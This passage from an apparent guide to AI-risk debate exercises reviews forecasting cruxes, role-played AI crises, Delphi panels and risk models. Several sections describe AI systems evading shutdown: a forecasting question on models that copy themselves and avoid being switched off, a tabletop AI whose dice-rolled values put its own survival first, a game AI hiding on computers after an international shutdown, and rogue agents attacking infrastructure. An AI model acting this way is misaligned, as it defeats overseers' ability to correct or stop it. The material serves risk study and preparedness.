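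A chaos team and an order team could easily make the same mistake. If only the chaos team has to set out its scenario in steps, its case will look weaker just because it has more steps that could fail. The adjudicator should ask for the order team's steps too, and check whether either side has treated connected events as independent.

### What a crux is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the institute turned about eleven of the most promising into precise questions, which participants answered in roughly ten minutes each. They answered 33 of these questions and spent about an hour each on another four. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030.

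For each question, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and their forecast of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The institute could then work out their forecast if the answer was no, because a consistent person's current forecast is the average of the two. With *c* for the chance of a yes, the rule is

forecast now = *c* × (forecast if yes) + (1 − *c*) × (forecast if no)

Two people's answers determine the value of a crux. In an invented example, Ana is worried about a catastrophe and Ben isn't, and they consider whether a dangerous ability will appear in AI systems by 2030.

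| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 30 per cent | 2 per cent | 28 points |
| Chance that the ability appears | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | |
| Forecast if it appears | 50 per cent | 11 per cent | 39 points |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 points |

To find the expected gap, they need a single figure for the chance that the ability appears. The institute uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ana's odds are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 3, or a 25 per cent chance. The expected gap is therefore

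0.25 × 39 + 0.75 × 9 = 16.5 points

Ana and Ben can expect the answer to close 11.5 of the 28 points between them, or about 41 per cent. The institute calls this measure the "value of discrimination". A related measure, the "value of information", is how much an answer would change one person's estimate. The institute calculates both on a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

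The crux shrinks the expected gap between Ana's and Ben's forecasts because they disagree about how likely the ability is. If they gave it the same chance, the expected gap couldn't shrink, since their current forecasts would already average the two possible answers with the same weights. So it makes sense to look for an event that both people would interpret in roughly the same way but that one thinks is much more likely than the other does.

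The best real crux in the project was of this kind. The question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent. This question, in one of its two versions, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

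Rosenberg and colleagues still expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the middle pair, with the aliases Yael and Blake, narrowing it from 22.7 points to 21.48. (Plain averaging, as in the example, gives about 21.7.) A "no" would narrow the gap by reassuring Yael, but a "yes" would widen it to about 30 points because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake.

A small value was partly inevitable, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will later put it above 1 per cent. The project may also have missed better questions, and people can infer only so much from a single fact about 2030 about the seventy years after it.

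Some answers would push the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The answer mattered a great deal to the concerned group but wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's forecast at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Both groups trusted people who reasoned as they did, probably because they expected such people to change their minds only for good reasons.

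Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Faster economic growth in the United States and compulsory testing of AI systems made no difference to the median person in either group, and a question about cyberattacks made almost no difference. This makes it easier for people with incompatible long-run forecasts to debate near-term topics, but the outcome is unlikely to settle their long-run dispute.

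These measurements are unstable. One question was about two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, assuming a yes raised their median forecast of catastrophe to 37 per cent, but when they spent about an hour, the same assumption lowered it to 17 per cent, below their initial forecast. Participants had also expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some later lowered their forecasts because policymakers were paying attention.

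People could also seem to disagree about AI when they only interpret a forecasting question differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what would count as avoiding shutdown in the question about METR. It might be enough for a system's remaining copies to start new ones when one is switched off, or the system might have to break into secured computer clusters, which is far harder.

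*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, in the journal *Risk Analysis*) explores "the limits of adversarial collaboration", according to its subtitle. The essay *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticizes prominent forecasts for rarely including complete arguments or models, but rates Rosenberg and Karger's project the best of those it discusses because the project lists cruxes and measures them.

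### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. These were extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10, with AI as the cause. The groups' median forecasts were much closer:

| When at least one of these harms first happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
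|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, as Rosenberg and colleagues admit, so the similar totals are better evidence of the participants' general outlook than of what will happen by the year 3000.

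Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might decide against using the most powerful systems widely. An order team could make all three arguments about the next two years.

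The groups also agreed more on what to do than on what would happen. One participant saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60 per cent of people dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were far too high. When asked in the 2022 tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. A group may still be able to agree on its next few actions even if its members' forecasts stay far apart.

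### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI. Three concerned scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which AI systems did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

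| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Average | 9.7 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. All four questions were about what AI can do, and none was about whether it harms anyone or whether institutions cope, so the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy was not clearly related to how much long-term risk they expected.

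In the same check, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend. A chaos-and-order group could put the trend on its evidence sheet and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

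### Sincere opponents and assigned teams

Some of the obstacles in these projects should be smaller in a debate about the near term. Karger and colleagues partly blame distant deadlines for the lack of movement in people's views, and debaters will soon find out who was wrong about a proposition for next year. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament also often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so people who disagree sharply about the long run may give almost the same private forecasts on the proposition.

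Assigned advocates might concede points more easily than people defending their life's work, but they might also start to believe the case they were given, as debaters do. These projects can't show which effect would be stronger because nobody in them argued an assigned side. The projects do suggest that a group shouldn't count the debate as a failure when its members' forecasts still differ, since eight weeks of careful discussion barely changed the forecasts of people who understood each other well.

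Two of the institute's methods would fit into an afternoon. Before cross-examination, each team could summarise the other's case until the other team accepts the summary, so that neither spends half an hour attacking claims the other didn't make. After the debate, participants could estimate how much the answer to the main crux would tell them by writing down three probabilities: that the answer is yes, that the proposition is true if the answer is yes, and that it is true if the answer is no. In the fictional debate about software flaws, the crux might be whether Anthropic will let AI replace most human review of its findings by June 2027. The probabilities should reflect the participants' own beliefs, not their team's case.

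## What have role-played AI crises shown?

People who play governments and AI companies in an invented crisis tend to race, keep secrets and negotiate too late. When the crisis is a mysterious attack, they also spend much of their time working out what happened. Role-play is therefore good at exposing plans that depend on someone else's cooperation. It is weaker evidence of how a real crisis would end, because the ending usually comes from dice, a script or the group's opinion.

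### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record of the AI role-playing games. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began with an unstructured role-play in 2017 and turned it into a game with rules two years later. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play two governments and two technology companies. These are typically the United States, China, an American company such as Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent.

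Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results at once. A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so a government that uses both on winning an election has none left for AI safety. These actions can be almost anything, from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan. Teams also divide their research capacity among projects, and they can keep either kind of move secret.

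AI advances along a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries have to come before others. In the online version, one branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and another covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and last level is "radically transformative AI", whose effects on society would rival those of farming or the steam engine. Along the way, new products cause harms that players can try to reduce. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, as well as a global stability score that starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

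Dice help settle American presidential elections and contested moves such as cyberattacks, with odds that depend on earlier events in the game. The most important roll comes when a team deploys radically transformative AI, because it determines whether the system is safe. Even careful teams usually have to make this roll.

Several teams often reach this point on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending, so the race makes a bad ending more likely even if no team becomes more careless. Suppose each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure). The chance of a good ending is then 70 per cent if one team deploys, 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) if two do, and 34 per cent if three do.

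### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* is a retrospective by the three lead facilitators of 43 games, which took almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. They recall companies in the games telling governments how much safety mattered while putting most of their own research into getting ahead. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

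Governments usually reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were already pursuing radically transformative AI. Players formed national blocs. Those playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at one table, though nobody had told them to. American companies more often wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation, and more often acted without their government's knowledge.

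The leading bloc risked both attack and theft. In quite a few games, the second-place bloc attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI system. Late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in hacking, so a single theft could erase a lead that had taken years to build.

Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators saw the best chances when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict ways to check compliance. Agreements drafted hurriedly at the end often collapsed. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

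The facilitators also came to think that a treaty should guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A state that expects to survive its rival's victory has less reason to attack first.

Games often went better when players paused development before the final level to check that their systems were safe. So players could stop at that stage, but not once they had the technology. An order team that relies on a company stopping at the last moment should expect the chaos team to cite this pattern, and would find a commitment already in force easier to defend.

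### How much comes from the rules and the players?

The designers built some of these patterns into the game. They set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it less surprising that governments were slow. An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, such as a test of opposition in Congress. This probably helps explain why China seemed better at coordinating its own side.

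The rules may also help explain why nobody waited. A team that holds back on the final turn may finish the game without winning, whereas a real company would still exist the following year. If about 40 independent teams had faced the choice and all had gone ahead, the true rate of waiting among such players would probably be below about 7 per cent. That would be a fairly precise estimate of how people play this game, but it wouldn't show what a board of directors would do with its own company at stake.

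The game's designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to make players question their assumptions. They later found the game's pace surprisingly close to that of real progress.

The evidence from the 43 games comes mostly from the facilitators' memories. They had filled in a record for only 17 games. Each of the three facilitators listed the patterns they remembered, using those records and some reports to clients as reminders, and a fourth researcher then led them in grouping the lists. The same three people had helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and co-written the paper. They acknowledge all this, but "often" and "usually" are still impressions rather than counts. An observer who had no part in the design could produce much better evidence by recording the same kinds of events in every game.

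The players were also an unusual group. Most games were arranged through word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 included people working, or training to work, on AI or its governance. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk. Players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing China than a Western country. The facilitators' impression that China behaved more consistently than the United States may therefore mostly reflect how Western players imagine China.

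The unusual players make the finding about delay more striking, however, because many of them knew the arguments for caution better than the average executive does and still went ahead.

### Playing the AI

Intelligence Rising has no team for the AI itself, but the tabletop exercise built on *AI 2027* has a player for it. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems help to build better ones and become superhuman by the end of 2027, with one disastrous ending and one better one. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. One participant played the US president and another the chief of staff, while a single person represented everyone working on AI safety.

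Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI that Adler played became more capable, including at training its successors. Dice determined the AI's values at the start, because the game's creators think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want. Adler's roll was a bad one for humanity, producing an AI that wasn't evil but, if forced to choose, would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity.

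As Adler points out, a human player can't think of everything a superintelligence would. So the exercise may make a hostile AI look easier to handle than it would be. But players can also give the AI abilities without anyone having to explain them.

This may have happened in another game, held in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and people from government. The AI rebelled openly, which gave the other players a very clear warning. They shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and one participant recalled that the humans had lost.

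The players lost largely because they agreed that they had. At the end, most thought the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone through manipulation, hacking or some method they hadn't considered. The players had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

A chaos team would have to defend that conclusion step by step, explaining how an AI on a few computers gets money and more computing power while governments are looking for it. The order team would have to explain who searches and with what tools. For a debate about the next few years, the group could leave out the superintelligence and ask how long an international shutdown would take, since a slow shutdown would be a problem with much weaker systems too.

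### When nobody knows who did it

RAND, where Herman Kahn once worked, runs shorter exercises. In its "Day After" sessions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), ten to sixteen people spend two hours on a crisis, with no preparation. They usually play senior officials advising the US president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. After they discuss what to do, they receive a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually got worse.

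*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions with a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, a cyberattack on robots, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

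Before the second briefing, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and tried to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly request while mobilising against China.

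The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A debate between chaos and order teams should also end with steps of this kind.

In all four sessions, players also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and private companies would have to help. Some suggested physical off switches, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over a network.

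Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the sessions are limited evidence of how a real committee would behave. The notetakers were also listening for missing capabilities and plans, so it is unsurprising that the players seemed to need many of them. But the dispute over China didn't depend on the notetakers, because any government in that position would face the same conflict between the possible responses.

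RAND has also published results from other scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers one called Two Moonshots, and a second *Infinite Potential* paper (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers Viral Uplift, which had 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

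| Scenario | Sessions | Crisis | A question that divided or delayed the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents attack machines and infrastructure | Who is responsible? |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it has got there | Is it worse to fall behind China or to build unsafe AI? |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to get similar weapons | Should governments restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups? |
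| European exercises | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then a rival model with few safeguards becomes free to download | When does this become a national crisis? |

In Two Moonshots, all the players advised the same president, but their views about AI still divided them. Those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. People evidently keep their own opinions about AI when they are assigned a role, so who plays can affect the result.

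The players in Viral Uplift gave top priority to better disease monitoring and earlier warnings. The experts at the violet-teaming workshop on biosurveillance had worried that an attacker could flood such a system with false alarms. An order team that relies on early warning would have to explain how officials would tell real alarms from false ones.

Shamir and colleagues report that the European officials lost time arguing about what they were facing, instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed threshold for calling something a national crisis. The officials also had no independent way to assess the AI model's risks and had to rely on its developer, a company their government had publicly backed and funded. A debate avoids the first problem because its proposition sets a threshold in advance, but debaters may then forget how long real officials could take to agree on one.

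Ambiguity also troubled players at an exercise in Washington in April 2025, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). They played American agencies and foreign governments, and received intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. The organisers concluded that existing ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Peter Huang, who attended, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

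RAND's players also wanted plans, and Huang's doubt is a good reason to keep the plans modest. Although a government can't describe every AI crisis in advance, it can decide who has the authority to disconnect a power station and whom that person should call first.

RAND says on its page for the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* that the centre has run hundreds of these simulations, far more than its published reports on the three American scenarios cover. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the report on Viral Uplift, says the simulations are meant for preparedness rather than prediction, and thinks they form a growing body of evidence on how people reason under deep uncertainty. Patterns that recur across hundreds of sessions would be much more convincing than any single group's decisions, and Smith and colleagues plan to look for such patterns across different scenarios.

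### A move the organisers didn't expect

Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day pilot in spring 2025. Students had invented press releases and intelligence reports for faculty members, who played governments, AI companies and other organisations. The clearest surprise came after the game's World Health Organization reported that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading in Central Asia. The player representing China closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which confused other countries and damaged the simulated world economy.

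Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said no one could have predicted that response, and thought it revealed a lot about how unprepared countries might react. One professor's move in one game is too little evidence for that conclusion, and testing whether role-players predict real decisions takes a different kind of experiment. But the surprise did show that the organisers' list of possible reactions was incomplete. A chaos team could look for evidence that a government would really do this.

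As tension over Taiwan rose, another player, representing OpenAI, pushed for military contracts with the slogan "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan." The group later discussed how the pursuit of profit could distort information and speed up an arms race. An order team that assumes companies will share what they know during a crisis should explain why sharing would be in the companies' interest.

### Companies rehearse the day after

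Real AI companies have also taken part in exercises. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports on a tabletop exercise that a branch of the US cybersecurity agency CISA hosted at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Participants said that an attack on an AI system would require a different response than an ordinary hack would.

By October 2026, top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. They expected the trigger to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off access to banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders thought such an event would happen within six to twelve months.

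OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's article gives no detail about roles, rules or results, so it shows what worries executives but not whether their companies would respond well.

Much of the planning concerns Congress, not the repair of damaged systems. Curi writes that executives know regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster, so they are trying to educate members of Congress beforehand. This could help a poorly informed legislature avoid a panicked mistake, but it could also help the companies escape rules they dislike. An order team that cites these preparations should say whether they would restore people's access to their money or only protect the companies.

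The article also reports that the planners expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly and run into trouble, because the economy depends heavily on AI construction and anyone can already download many capable models. A chaos team could use this prediction. However, a Democratic congressional aide pointed out that the parties had cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic, which an order team could cite as precedents.

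### Using role-play and debate together

Role-play is better than a debate between two teams for finding out how people react to each other when each knows only part of the situation. In Intelligence Rising, a government may sign a treaty without knowing that its partner is breaking it. Debating teams have trouble reproducing this because both can see the whole scenario and read the same evidence, so they can argue that officials would misunderstand each other but can't observe it happening.

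A debate is better than a role-play for testing the reasons to expect disorder or recovery. In RAND's sessions, the organisers write the second briefing beforehand, so players never find out whether their first response would have worked. In Intelligence Rising, dice determine whether a powerful system is safe, and in the Washington game, the players' shared opinion settled whether the hidden AI would win. Those were reasonable ways to finish an exercise on time, but they skipped the question of why disorder or recovery would follow, which a chaos team and an order team would spend the whole morning debating.

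A group that has run a role-play can therefore look for the moment when dice, a script or general agreement replaced an explanation, and write a proposition about it. After Robot Insurgency, for example, the teams could debate this:

> Seven days after the attack, the US government has publicly named who or what was responsible, and it still stands by that answer ninety days later.

The order team would argue that this is true in the scenario, and would have to say which agency finds the evidence and why other countries believe it. The chaos team could point to the pressure to blame China before the evidence is available. Either way, the group would learn more about what attribution requires than from hearing again that attribution is important.

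Organisers can also use a role-play to test a team's claim. Suppose an order team claims that card payments would resume within ninety days of an attack because the banks, the finance ministry and the cybersecurity agency would agree on a safe restart. The organisers could assign each of these roles to a different person and brief each player privately. They would tell the banks' player how much money the banks are losing, the agency's player that the attackers may still be inside the network, and the ministry's player that shops are running out of cash. The players would then have an hour to agree on a restart date.

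Six groups could play this, three with a rule about who makes the final decision and three without. If only the groups with the rule agree in time, the order team should have to show that such a rule exists in real life. Six games would be too few to measure how much the rule helps, but the players could explain what stopped them from agreeing. The chaos team could then use those explanations in the next debate. Smith and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for Robot Insurgency, in which future players might be able to trace the attack quickly.

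## How does the method compare with other ways of looking ahead at technology risk?

A debate between a chaos team and an order team is good at finding the step where a scenario stops being plausible, but it estimates the scenario's likelihood poorly and covers only one future. Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and risk models give probabilities, while scenario sets cover more futures. Role-play has a good record of predicting what people in a conflict will decide, which none of the other methods does well.

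### Forecasting tournaments

The organisers of a forecasting tournament write precise questions, collect probabilities from many people and score them once the outcomes are known. They can then give more weight to forecasters with good records. Each question requires few resources, but the outcomes must be known soon enough for people to learn from them. This was a problem for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because its main questions ran to 2100.

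Bots have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. An organisation that can't afford professional forecasters can now get similar probabilities from software, at least on questions like these.

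Forecasters with strong records can still be badly wrong about AI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but also guessed far too low on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, predicting a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 when models reached 94 per cent by September.

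Those errors concern how fast AI improves and sells, so they don't show that forecasters also underestimate the harm it does. An order team should still worry about these errors if its case depends on defenders having several years to prepare.

### Delphi panels

Experts on a Delphi panel answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and can change their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague than it is in a room where two teams are arguing.

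For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 finished all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21 per cent, falling to 12 per cent if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

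These alarming numbers group very different outcomes under the word "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year. An expert could therefore predict a "catastrophe" and mean only very expensive harm of a kind that already happens. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

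A reader also can't add the risks up to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and a single AI-assisted attack could count under several of them. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. With overlap, the panel's answers are consistent with a combined chance as low as about 22 per cent, its highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

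The panel also consisted of AI risk specialists rather than forecasters with a tested record. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The panellists also rated only the risks they specialised in. When they could all choose three top concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity.

Retelling a Delphi result can change its meaning. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) presents the higher estimates as what experts expect "if no action is taken". The experts were actually told to assume that existing practices would continue without additional measures against AI risks. Their estimates therefore already account for existing police forces, bank regulators and security teams, so an order team can't count these again as a reason to lower the estimates.

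Members of a Delphi panel never have to answer hostile questions. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve some of the disagreements their panel couldn't. That seems optimistic, since eight weeks of adversarial collaboration hardly changed participants' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's project.

### Quantitative risk models

A risk model breaks a danger into quantities that someone can estimate separately, then calculates the total. Murray and colleagues use four for cybercrime: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. In an invented case, 100 groups make 10 attempts a year each, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is

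100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year

If AI raises all four quantities by 20 per cent, the damage roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), to about $21 million. So AI can double the harm without greatly changing any one quantity. But an analyst who overestimates every quantity by a fifth will also get a total about twice as high as it should be.

Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind and linked each quantity to AI systems' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine experts supplied estimates for one model, and AI systems playing the role of experts supplied them for all nine. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the estimated ranges many times, to show how uncertain the totals were. In seven of the nine models, expected damage was greater from attackers using the AI of 2025 than from attackers without it.

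The human experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They publish the figures so that critics can point to the ones they think are wrong. That is also a good reason to give such a model to a chaos team and an order team. If one team thinks the damage will double and the other doesn't, they can at least find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the quality of the defences.

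### Scenario sets

Scenario sets give planners several different futures in which to try a policy. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on its set from August 2024 to April 2025. Its staff started with 25 factors that could shape AI and kept nine, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. Treating each of the nine as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The staff discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity.

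CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. The "Plateau" scenario comes closest to a debate between chaos and order. In it, AI progress stalls by late 2026, and a leading company bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors flee, and people gradually get used to helpful, limited AI. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. Hackers remove its safeguards and overwhelm shops and local governments with ransomware.

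The two endings of "Plateau" differ because the training run produces different results, whereas a debate would hold that result constant and ask whether local governments could cope with the ransomware. "Plateau" would have been a bad forecast, since AI progress in 2026 went the opposite way, as the FrontierMath scores show. But a town council can still use the second ending to check whether its backups work.

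The share of bad endings in a scenario set isn't an estimate of their probability. CFG left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. Its staff didn't think such futures were unlikely, but they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the set small. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it makes the set more pessimistic than the staff's own expectations.

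Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, presents four scenarios from 2026 in *Foresight on AI* and also says they are not predictions. Many of its examples are comic strips and invented documents, some dated 2035. In "Algorithms in the shadows", a woman with good credit can't find out why 22 landlords have rejected her. The landlords' shared AI system has marked her down for "frequent nightly visitors". The visitor is her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights. An order team would find this story difficult to handle, because the rental market in it works well for the landlords.

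### Threatcasting and red teaming

Threatcasting, which the futurist Brian David Johnson developed, starts with a future harm and works backwards. Small groups hear from specialists, then write about a particular person in a particular place who suffers from a threat about ten years ahead. They then list "gates", actions defenders could take to prevent or soften the harm, and "flags", signs outside the defenders' control that it is getting closer. *The New Dogs of War* (2017) applied the method to weaponised AI. The example is old for such a fast-moving subject, but the method doesn't depend on the technology.

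A chaos team could borrow threatcasting's backward reasoning, and its distinction between gates (actions a group can take) and flags (warning signs) would help any group that confuses the two. But threatcasting has no opposing team to ask why nobody used the gates. The groups assume from the start that the harm happens, so they can easily write a story in which no defender responds.

A red team attacks a real plan or system, so its work is more concrete. The 2026 violet-teaming pilot on biosurveillance, for instance, exposed the danger of false alarms. But the owner can't tell from a list of weaknesses which ones an attacker will use. A red team that works for only one organisation may also miss problems that arise between organisations.

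### Can role-play predict what people will do?

RAND and others use role-played AI crises to prepare officials, but don't claim that the players' choices predict real ones. Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, tested whether role-play can predict decisions in ordinary conflicts.

Green gave people disguised descriptions of real disputes and a list of possible outcomes for each. In one dispute, Syria had dammed the Euphrates in 1975, Iraq was running short of water, and both armies were gathering at the border. The possible outcomes were that Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Some students chose the outcome they thought most likely, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Other students played the people involved and acted out their meeting, and Green counted the decision they reached as their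 forecast.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reported results for six conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three more and dropped one of the original six, a case about a company's drug policy, because it involved no interaction with another party.

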